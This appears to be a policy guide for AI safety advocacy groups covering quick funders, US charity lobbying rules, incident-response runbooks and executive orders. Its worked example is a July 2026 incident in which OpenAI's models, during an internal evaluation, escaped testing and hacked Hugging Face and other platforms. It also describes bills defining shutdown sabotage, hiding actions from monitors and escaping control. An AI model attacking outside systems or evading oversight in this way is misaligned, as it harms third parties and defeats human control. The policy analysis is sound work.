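Seventeen days later, The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) announced a fund for neglected software of this kind, backed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The first dozen backers pledged $3.6 million over three years, according to CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*. The total had reached $5.4 million by the end of May, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure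 Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). The companies had been easy to persuade. The foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, told Ars Technica, "We should have done this three years ago" (quoted by MacSurfer).

On 29 May, 52 days after the disclosure, The Linux Foundation (2014) named the first recipients. OpenSSL would get two full-time developers and a security audit. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) found that large changes to the code began only in February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed. The team spent those months recruiting, writing policies and planning, and first met face to face in late 2014. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month as before.

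It is hard to say how much of this the Initiative's money achieved, because Walden studied a single project, Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL a great deal of attention, and other donations paid for two more developers. The delay is still informative because OpenSSL first had to build a team, whereas Fast Grants paid people who already had labs, staff and a research question. OpenSSL's new developers took more than two months to agree on a style guide, so a two-month legislative window would have closed before they did.

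The Initiative soon began to resemble an ordinary funder. By June 2015, it had renewed its annual grant to OpenSSL and was spending nearly $500,000 on three new projects, and its steering committee was meeting quarterly to consider proposals (The Linux Foundation, *Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative Funds Three New Projects*, 2015). In August 2020, the foundation folded the Initiative's work into the new Open Source Security Foundation. Quarterly meetings are too slow for an emergency, but they can work for software maintenance, which requires paying people for years. AI advocates may need similar long-term funding to follow through after a law passes.

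### AI funders with a fast track in late 2026

Some AI safety funders take months to decide and others confirm in days, according to *Find funding fast*, a mid-2026 post by Manifund, a platform that specialises in quick funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full grant rounds take six to eight months, so it also runs Speculation Grants, a programme that accepts requests all year. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses volunteers, who can each approve requests from their own budget. In February 2025, about 40 volunteers had roughly $20 million between them, according to a copy of the fund's page on Granted AI. The fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* explains that volunteers' budgets grow when a later full round supports the projects they picked, which gives them a reason to choose well. The fund says most organisations get their money within a month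 of approval, but this does not include the wait for approval.

Over 95% of the applications that the fund evaluated in past full rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure doesn't measure how many requests for Speculation Grants fail, because applications normally enter the round by receiving one.

Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", specialists who can make grants without asking a committee. Manifund says it raised $2.25 million for them for 2025, with typical grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It also says it can get money from a recommendation to a bank account in under a week "when needed". It was raising money again in 2026, and its *Who we'd like as regrantors* suggests budgets of $50,000 each if it could raise $2 million.

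The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors and lists governance among its interests. Its Manifund profile, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, lists more than $30 million raised and over 150 grants committed. According to a draft guide by Manifold Markets (2025), the fund has no application form, and its manager, JueYan Zhang, approaches groups or hears from them directly. This probably saves time mainly for people Zhang already knows.

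| Fast track | Stated speed | Money | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation Grants | Most paid within a month of approval | About $20 million in budgets (February 2025) | One of about 40 volunteers |
| Manifund regranting | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed | $2.25 million for 2025 | One regrantor |
| AISTOF | "Structured to be fast" | Over $30 million raised since 2023 | The fund manager |

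There are smaller and newer options too. Manifund recommends Rapid Grants from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. It also says that the researcher Leo Gao asked for help with a scheme of $10,000 grants and opened it the same day. By the time of Manifund's post, Gao had made ten grants, mainly for technical work. EA Funds has announced a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects, including governance work, and plans to make grants quickly and accept that some projects will fail.

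All these speeds are promises, and independent figures for how long applicants actually wait are hard to find. The promises also count from different starting points. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants more usefully promised applicants a reply within 14 days of applying on its fast track and 30 to 60 days otherwise. A group that expects to depend on a quick funder can test it by sending a small, genuine request in a quiet month and noting the dates of application, decision and payment. It should also prepare its paperwork in advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays individuals only through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives money on their behalf, and finding one in the week after an incident would use up much of the time saved.

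There may also be fewer independent decision-makers than the list of funds suggests. Zhang, for example, is one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors as well, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. A group whose proposal Zhang dislikes could therefore find it harder to get money from two funds.

Manifund's favourite example of the value of moving early is a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund chose this example itself, and it concerns technical research that succeeded over three years, so it is weak evidence of whether a $30,000 grant in the week after an incident would change a bill.

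Most of these funders want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A group worried about overregulation would need other sources, such as Emergent Ventures, whose early backing came from libertarian donors. AI companies don't need grants, because they already employ lobbyists and a chief executive can approve an advertising campaign within a day.

### Four ways to keep money ready

A group can hold its own reserve. The director can then hire a lawyer within the hour, because nobody outside the group has to approve the spending. The money earns interest in a savings account, and the main drawback is that the group can't use it for other work this year. Groups tend to spend their reserves on ordinary deficits, though, and some donors dislike giving to an organisation with cash in the bank. A board can protect the reserve with a written rule on what it is for, how much the director may spend alone,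 and when the group must refill it.

A funder can instead approve a grant in advance and release it when a defined event occurs. This suits larger sums, because the funder's board has time to debate the plan beforehand and keeps the money until the event. The trigger is hard to define. Suppose a foundation had promised a group $100,000 once a developer or government confirmed that an AI model had carried out a serious cyberattack. The Hugging Face hack would have met that condition five days after it was disclosed, when OpenAI identified its models' involvement. It would never have met a trigger that required deaths. A looser trigger, such as "a major AI incident", would have led the funder and the group to argue over whether it had been met, just when the group needed the money.

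No wording will cover every event, so it helps to name one person at the foundation, and a deputy, who can declare within a day that an event is close enough to count. The grant should also have an end date, so that the two sides don't spend years waiting for an event that never happens. After that date, the group may use the money for its normal work or the foundation may take it back.

Delegated grantmakers, such as Manifund's regrantors, can respond to events that no trigger covers and fund groups that nobody expected to need. But they are also likely to fund people they know, and one person's bad judgement goes unchecked. Public declarations of interest would help, as would requiring a second person to approve any grant to the grantmaker's employer or close colleagues.

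Unrestricted support lets a group move staff to a new problem the next morning without asking its funder. In March 2020, virologists had grants but lacked permission to redirect them. In the Fast Grants survey, 78% of respondents said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing money freely. A funder that won't give unrestricted grants could at least add a sentence to its ordinary ones allowing the recipient to redirect, for instance, a quarter of the money for 90 days after telling the funder. This costs almost nothing, but it only helps a group reassign the staff it already has. A group that has committed its whole budget to salaries will still have no cash for an outside lawyer.

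Generous support may also make people less hurried. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used a survey experiment to ask academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research. They found that longer and larger grants reduced the academics' focus on speed. Advocacy groups may react differently, since Congress sets their deadlines.

For the first two or three days, only money the group already controls is likely to help. A delegated grantmaker can help from the second week, and a triggered grant can pay for the months of work on amendments. A small group that can arrange only one of these should probably start with the reserve, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's promise.

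### What US charities may spend on lobbying

A group that has the cash may still be unsure whether it can legally spend it on lobbying on a bill. US charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may lobby as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of what they do, a test that Political Law Briefing (2026) calls vague. Most can choose a clearer rule under section 501(h) by filing Form 5768 with the IRS. The choice applies to the tax year in which the charity files, so a charity could file after an incident in July and still be covered for that tax year.

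The 501(h) rule sets a dollar limit that depends on the charity's spending on its exempt purposes. That is most of its budget, but it leaves out investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs, as Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* explains. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* give this result:

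| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

The 5% rate continues above $2 million in spending until the lobbying limit reaches its maximum of $1 million, which applies to every charity that spends $17 million or more.

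Grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill, has a lower limit. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, treats this spending separately, and PolicyRisk gives the limit as 25% of the overall one. The charity in the example may therefore spend up to $62,500 on such appeals. This spending counts toward the $250,000 limit, so if the charity spends the full $62,500, it has $187,500 left for talking to legislators directly.

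Few small groups will reach the overall limit. At a hypothetical $75 an hour, the 400 hours of work on the incident-reporting bill in the earlier example would cost $30,000, or 12% of the allowance, even if every hour counted as lobbying. Much of it wouldn't count, because research that takes no position on a bill is not lobbying, and neither is technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. Unpaid volunteers' time doesn't count toward the limit either. The $62,500 grassroots limit is easier to reach, because a burst of advertising could use it up in a week.

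The 501(h) limits also cover only legislation. A charity can try to influence an executive order, an agency rule or a summit declaration without using any of its allowance, but a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation.

A charity that goes over the limit in a crisis owes tax but doesn't automatically lose its exemption. If the charity in the example spent $350,000 on lobbying in one year, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $100,000, or $25,000. It risks its exemption only if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of what the formula allowed. The regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, give the example of a charity that spent $420,000 over four years against an allowance of $355,000. It spent 118% of its allowance, so it would pay some tax and stay exempt.

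Charities may not take part in political campaigns at all, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) sets out, so the gun-control movement's spending on state races had to come from other kinds of organisation. Many advocacy groups set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without a dollar limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts to it.

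Private foundations face the strictest rules. They cannot use the 501(h) formula, and a heavy tax effectively bans them from paying for lobbying. They can still support charities that lobby, and the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990) sets the current rules for doing so. A foundation may give a charity general support that isn't earmarked for lobbying, and the charity may then decide to spend some of it on lobbying. A foundation may also fund a specific project that includes lobbying, up to the amount of the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $200,000 response to an AI incident, with $60,000 of it for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $140,000, and the charity has to raise the rest elsewhere, for example from individual donors.

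These rules affect how a foundation should word a grant that pays out only if a specified event occurs. A promise to pay $100,000 "to pass the incident-reporting bill" if an attack occurs would be earmarked for lobbying, no matter how early the board approved it. The foundation could instead promise the same sum as general support, or for legal analysis and public briefings, and the charity could use its own reserve to pay for meetings where it asks a senator to sponsor the bill.

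## Acting in the first days after an incident

Money, a draft bill and a list of experts are of no use until someone decides that an event calls for them, and there may be very little time to decide. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On 23 July, members of the House introduced two AI bills. An outside group that first learned of the hack from OpenAI's statement had two days to suggest changes to either bill before it was introduced.

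The table divides the first days into eight steps for a small group that already has a draft bill on incident reporting. The times are untested suggestions.

| Step | When | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hour 0 | The person on watch sees a credible report and messages the director and two colleagues |
| Verify | Hours 0–12 | An expert on call checks what happened and whether AI played a part |
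| Decide on activation | Hour 12 | The director, or a named deputy, chooses between watching, preparing quietly and full activation |
| Agree the request | Hours 12–24 | Staff and close allies check the draft against the facts and settle on one thing to ask for |
| Contact officials | Hours 24–48 | Staff phone the aides they know, then email the rest of the relevant committees |
| Publish | Days 2–3 | The group posts a one-page explanation and the text of its proposal |
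| Brief journalists | Days 2–4 | One spokesperson takes calls, with an expert available for technical questions |
| Hand over | Day 10 | A named person takes over the bill, the contacts and the unanswered questions |

Briefing officials before publishing a proposal lets their aides explain it when a reporter calls, instead of having to defend not having heard of it.

### What goes into a runbook

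Some AI safety advocates argued in 2026 that every AI organisation should write these steps down in advance. They compare the situation to February 2020, when COVID-19 was about to become the most important issue in the world. If AI reaches a similar point, they expect officials to use whatever ideas and people are already available, as they did after the September 11 attacks and in the 2008 financial crisis. But many advocates in the field, when asked for their own plan, can offer little more than flying to Washington and talking to everyone they know.

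The proposed runbook contains specific tasks for the one to three crises an organisation thinks most likely, and staff update it twice a year. The guess about which crisis will come is probably wrong, but the plan still helps because many of the tasks, such as phoning a committee's staff, are the same in any crisis.

"Engage Congress" is too vague for a runbook. A usable line would be "Within two hours of activation, the policy director phones the chief counsel of the House Homeland Security Committee; if the director is unreachable, the deputy does it." Writing a line this specific can also expose missing contacts. If nobody at the organisation has met the chief counsel, it should arrange a meeting this month.

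A runbook should also plan for tired staff. The US Digital Service, which sent technologists to rescue failing government systems, advises teams in its crisis playbook to protect themselves and to set up repeatable processes quickly (USDS, 2026). A group of six could work in two shifts, keep a shared log of who has called whom, and bar anyone from sending a public statement alone late at night.

There is little evidence on how well runbooks work. Their supporters report that this kind of planning helped some groups respond to the July hack, but they give no details, and nobody has compared groups that had a runbook with groups that didn't.

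### The July 2026 incident by date

The models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The policy timeline starts with a draft from June.

- **4 June.** Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a discussion draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
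- **13 July.** This is the date on the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems.
- **21 July.** OpenAI said that the agent ran on its own models, which it had been testing.
- **23 July.** Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned one part of the June draft into a bill, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
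- **31 July.** The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). More than 40 organisations called for a congressional investigation in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).
- **10 August.** Rep. Suhas Subramanyam and other lawmakers wrote to OpenAI for more information. Later that month he was pushing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).
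- **3 September.** Two more House members introduced a bill telling a federal standards agency to write guidelines for securing AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described Washington as slow to respond.
- **16 September.** Trahan and Rep. Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act at once, announced in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The same morning, Everett and Gold reported that the window before the midterm elections was nearly shut.
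- **17 September.** Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
- **30 November.** The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported.

The window before the elections therefore lasted about two months from the first disclosure, but the two main bills, which both had earlier drafts, appeared in its first week. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July post from the Canary Institute, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. According to the post, people who read the June draft closely sent in suggestions, and the July bill fixed many of the draft's gaps. Groups that waited for the incident had a few days to influence the text, compared with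 several weeks for those that commented in June.

By 23 July, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, and Senator Mark Warner had spoken with OpenAI employees, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Before the disclosure, Warner had suggested requiring companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. He then cited the incident as the reason this was needed.

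### Noticing and verifying

Anyone who noticed Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July had a week before the bills appeared, rather than the two days left after 21 July. But until 21 July, a careful group could say only that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, not whose agent it was. A group that had guessed at a foreign government or a criminal gang would have had to withdraw its statement on the day it most needed officials to listen.

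A run of outages would be a harder test. Suppose an email service, a bank, a phone network and an airline each have an outage within the same week, and people start to blame AI. Officials and the companies then say they have no evidence that the outages are linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

An advocate could easily mistake the outages in such a week for an AI attack, because they would be sudden and visible and would affect many people. If a group announced an attack on the second day, the government and several large companies would contradict it by the end of the week.

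Verification can also uncover a smaller claim that is true. In the example, the group might learn that the bank's systems failed because its engineers had rushed to patch a software flaw that an AI model had found. The group could then accurately say that AI was adding to the pressure on people who maintain important systems, and that this had contributed to one of the four outages.

The smaller claim supports a different policy. A power to shut down AI models would not help the bank, but money for testing patches or an agreed schedule for disclosing flaws might. A group that has prepared only a shutdown bill should hold it back if just the smaller claim is verified.

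In practice, the person verifying an event needs answers to four questions:

1. Has the affected organisation, or someone with access to its records, confirmed the event?
2. Has anyone with that access said that AI was involved, or is this a guess from outside?
3. Could an ordinary fault explain it?
4. If there are several events, what connects them besides the date?

"Nobody knows yet" is an acceptable answer to any of these questions. USDS advises its teams to question the problem they are given and to prioritize getting accurate information to decision-makers. If a caller tells an aide that three of four outages have ordinary explanations and the fourth is still unexplained, the aide has learned something useful and has a reason to take the next call.

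### Deciding whether to activate

Advocates of runbooks warn that when an organisation activates wrongly, it damages the credibility of everyone else working on the issue. But they also think fear of doing this will make most organisations activate too late, so they advise against worrying much about it.

A simple calculation shows when that advice holds. Let *p* be the chance that an event opens a window for the group's proposal, *B* the benefit of acting early if it does, and *C* the loss from a false alarm. Activating is worth it when the expected benefit, *pB*, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*C*, which is true whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

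Suppose the benefit is 10 points and a false alarm costs the group 5. It should then activate if the chance is above 5/15, or 33%. But a false alarm also costs its allies, whose calls officials may stop returning. If their loss is another 10 points, the total cost is 15 and the threshold rises to 15/25, or 60%. A group that counts only its own losses will therefore activate too readily, which is the opposite of what the advocates expect. (All these numbers are invented.)

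Quiet preparation has a much lower threshold, and is worthwhile at any chance above 6%. Phoning two experts, rereading the draft and clearing the next day's meetings might lose half a point if nothing comes of it, and keep 8 of the 10 points if something does. The advice not to worry is therefore sound for work that nobody outside the group sees, but much weaker for public statements.

For this reason, a runbook should have at least two levels of activation. On 16 July, a confirmed attack by an unidentified AI agent would have justified quiet preparation, and OpenAI's statement on 21 July would have justified full activation. The four outages in the invented example would justify a few hours of preparation and then a decision to stop. One person should be able to start the preparation without permission. Before full activation, the group can quickly check its judgment by calling two allied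 groups, which would share the consequences of a mistake and may know something it doesn't.

### Agreeing on the request

A group should check both its own draft and any bill it plans to endorse against the facts of the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, probably would not have covered the July hack.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, escaping human control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. But the definition counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.) The definition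 of a loss of control has the same exclusion. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, OpenAI said that the July hack "occurred during an internal evaluation".

The sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to the hack. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the July hack and an earlier dispute over Anthropic's models. Four days after the bill was introduced, TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) noted that the event that helped spur the bill might not qualify under it.

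A government lawyer could try to argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the models reached Hugging Face. But a company would have a good reply, because the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill also covers companies that make their technology available to others, but one of the two models was unreleased.

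The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers test whether models will resist being shut down, and a company that had to report every such result might run fewer tests. The bill could instead exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test. Adding a phrase such as "unless the technology affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test" would have covered the attack on Hugging Face while still excluding ordinary testing.

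The FRONTIER Act fits the July incident better, though it has gaps of its own.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
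| Does a loss of control during testing count? | No | Probably |
| Who could order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident | Secretary of Commerce, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million a day for defying an order |
| Effect on state laws | No general preemption | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting |

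*Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author isn't a lawyer, says the FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" trigger probably covers any model that escapes its test environment, whether or not it does harm. The Canary Institute planned to ask the sponsors to define the term to make this reading certain. It also wanted the bill to require more detail in each report. The bill would give the government no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident, while the AI Kill Switch Act includes subpoenas.

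The public would not have learned of the escape much sooner under either reporting deadline. OpenAI first found evidence of it on 18 or 19 July, according to Covino and colleagues. If the deadlines had run from then, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 21 or 22 July, about when OpenAI spoke publicly, and the AI Kill Switch Act by 2 or 3 August. But a legal duty would also apply to a company that preferred to keep quiet. Covino and colleagues think existing laws in California, Illinois and New York would probably not have forced OpenAI to report, because the incident fell below their thresholds.

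A request to a legislator can be for a letter of questions instead of a bill, since a letter can go out the same day without a vote. The IAPS memo lists six questions about the incident and five for the wider industry, such as how many times in the past year a model acted outside its authorised limits. The memo also recommends making clear that the voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order covers models a company is using only internally.

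The same event can support very different policy requests. Hugging Face reported that the safety restrictions on leading commercial models had hampered its defence, and the House subcommittee raised this problem in its letter, along with OpenAI's failure to notice the attack. A group that wants fewer restrictions on AI for security work therefore had as good an opening as one that wants more control over developers, and IAPS asked for both. Even the phrase "kill switch" is ambiguous. Senator John Kennedy's bill would let companies control the switch, as Everett and Gold reported, while Lieu's would let the government order its use.

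Allies can disagree about preemption too. Public Citizen's letter asked Congress to preserve states' power to adopt stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have limited that power. An organisation that signed the letter and then urged Congress to pass the bill unchanged would have had to explain the inconsistency. This is a good reason to decide what to ask for before signing anything.

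### Contacting officials

Phone calls to existing contacts come first, but most groups know only a few offices and have to email the rest. The best evidence on how to write those emails comes from *Cutting through the noise during crisis by enhancing the relevance of research* (2022), which reports four randomised trials by researchers at Penn State and elsewhere.

The researchers emailed fact sheets to state legislators, their staff and federal staff. Each trial had a different subject.

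| Trial | Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COVID-19 | 3,403 |
| 2 | Exploitation | 6,846 |
| 3 | Police violence | 3,488 |
| 4 | Domestic violence | 3,888 |

The researchers called these trials "rapid-cycle" because each was quick to run and could inform the next. They randomly assigned recipients to get either an ordinary subject line or one with the legislator's name or district in it, then measured engagement with the emails. For the COVID-19 work, engagement meant the share of recipients who opened the message or clicked a link, according to COVID Information Commons' *Award Abstract #2030660*.

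Tailored subject lines increased engagement in three of the four trials, two of the researchers report in *Increasing the reach of science using tailored and targeted messages* (Scott and Pugel, 2022). The abstract of the published article calls the improvement consistent, which slightly overstates it. Legislators on a committee that handled the subject were more likely to engage, and committee membership predicted engagement better than the severity of the problem in their state. Public statements were a poor guide to engagement. Legislators who had spoken more about policing were more likely to engage with the policing email, but those who had spoken more about COVID-19 were less likely to engage with the COVID-19 email.

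The committee finding is weaker evidence than the finding on subject lines, because researchers can't randomly assign legislators to committees. Members of a judiciary committee may open more emails about policing because they already cared about policing when they joined. Whatever the reason, committee membership is still useful for deciding whom to email first.

These results suggest that an AI group should start with the committees that would handle the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act went to House Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A group supporting both bills would need two lists of committee members, and could prepare them, with each member's district, months before any incident.

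The trials have serious limits as a guide to the first days of an AI crisis. Someone who opens an email may not read it, let alone change a bill because of it, and some email software records an open when nobody has looked at the message. Legislators may also be more suspicious of requests to support a proposal than of the fact sheets the researchers sent. The researchers didn't test whether the same message works better on day two than on day ten. The trials mostly covered long-running problems during a difficult period, so they provide little evidence about a week when every office is getting calls about the same hack.

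In a later study, members of the team looked beyond opens and clicks to test whether emails connecting researchers with state legislators affected the legislators' use of research, and judged the approach effective (Scott et al., 2023). Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, which covers another of their later studies, warns that a sender who tells someone else's story may seem inauthentic. A Hugging Face employee could usefully describe the July attack in the first person, but an advocacy group would probably do better to state the facts and offer a call with an expert.

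Scott and Pugel themselves see email as a way to make first contact and think relationships matter more. In August, Subramanyam was asking for feedback on how to put containment rules into law, so a group could have responded that week by emailing his office two paragraphs of suggested text.

### Publishing and briefing journalists

During the COVID-19 pandemic, On Think Tanks, a website about how policy research organisations work, advised think tanks to produce short, well-presented material quickly, offer private briefings and keep specialists available at short notice. For an AI incident, a single page can cover what has happened, what nobody knows yet, what the group proposes and whom to call. It should carry a date and time, because facts change. On 28 July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms, so any page that named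 Hugging Face as the only victim needed correcting.

Several groups were ready when Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a release MacKenzie wrote before the introduction, announced the endorsement of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The sponsors' release quoted supporters from five organisations. Statements like these give journalists something to print on the day. But none of the five mentioned the testing exclusion, and an endorsement would have been a good time to ask for a fix.

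The July documents also show signs of haste. The sponsors' list of supporting organisations includes "AI and National Security Lead", which is a job title. A misplaced "not" in Public Citizen's letter turns one sentence into a request that Congress not treat a new industry alliance as further evidence that voluntary commitments have reached their limit. The signatories plainly meant the opposite. Neither error did any obvious harm, but a similar one in a bill's definitions could. A runbook can assign someone who hasn't worked on a document to read it before it goes out, which takes about twenty minutes.

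Journalists may get a bill's text before the public does. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says its reporters were the first to view the bill, and Axios got the September bill on AI agents first. Sponsors usually decide who sees a bill early, so an outside group should ask them before sharing a copy. The group can still offer reporters an expert who has read the text and will explain its strengths and weaknesses. On 23 July, such an expert could have told reporters covering the AI Kill Switch Act that it left out testing.

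### Handing over to longer work

By the tenth day, most of the staff need to return to other work, and one person should take over. That person needs the current draft, a list of the officials contacted and what staff promised each one, and any facts that might still change. The remaining work can take years, even after a great shock. The New Deal began more than three years after the stock market crash of October 1929.

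New openings kept appearing after the first burst of activity that followed the July hack. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction, according to people familiar with the talks (Semafor, cited by IAPP). OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. A group that still had someone in charge of its July material could have sent the senators an updated version instead of starting again.

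On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal rules, but the text of the bill had not followed by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, who objects to federal rules that stop states from going further, was drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

In early December 2026, neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. If this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Whoever took over the work in July should therefore ask Lieu's staff now to rewrite the testing exclusion in the next version.

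## Responding to executive orders and sudden legislative moves

Outsiders have less opportunity to influence an executive order than a bill. Anyone can read a bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act and ask its sponsors to change it, but the text of an order is usually secret until someone leaks it or the president signs it, and nobody votes on it. In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier AI while technology executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony.

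### How an executive order is made

An executive order usually starts with a presidential adviser or an agency. A small team writes a draft, and while the budget office and the agencies review it, Justice Department lawyers check whether the president has the legal power to issue it. White House staff then gather the last objections before the text reaches the president. Andrew Rudalevige's *By Executive Order* (2021) uses presidential archives to show that agencies propose and reshape many orders. A civil servant at the Commerce Department may therefore be a better contact than anyone in the West Wing.

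| Point in the process | Who can change the text | What an outside group can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | The adviser or agency official who wants an order | Supply a short memo naming the legal power, the responsible official and a deadline | Months or years |
| Draft circulates or leaks | Officials in the affected agencies and the White House | Send a reworded paragraph to the official whose agency it affects | Days |
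| Eve of signing | The president and whoever can reach him | Very little, unless an ally can phone the president | Hours |
| Agency deadlines | The officials named in the order | Answer calls for comment, offer technical help, publish proposed criteria | A month to a year |

An executive order needs only the president's signature, while a bill's sponsors have to win over hundreds of legislators. Officials can consult whomever they like on an order, and a single objection from someone the president trusts can undo weeks of negotiation between agencies. The people who can influence an order also change as it moves toward signing. For example, an agency lawyer may be able to fix a definition during drafting but not on the morning of the signing.

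### From Mythos to the order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank executives to an urgent meeting. Anthropic's announcement created this policy window before anything had gone wrong, so a group watching only for accidents would have missed it.

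Officials then spent weeks negotiating an order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should test models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him on social media. The leading AI companies received briefings on the draft, and at least two, Anthropic and OpenAI, indicated they favoured its voluntary testing system.

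Details leaked the day before the planned signing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies would share models with the government "at least 90 days" before public release. The full draft, later printed in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, had "up to 90 days" before release to "other trusted partners", so the leaked summary had presented a maximum as a minimum. A group reacting to a leak should say that it is responding to press reports and save detailed comments for the full text.

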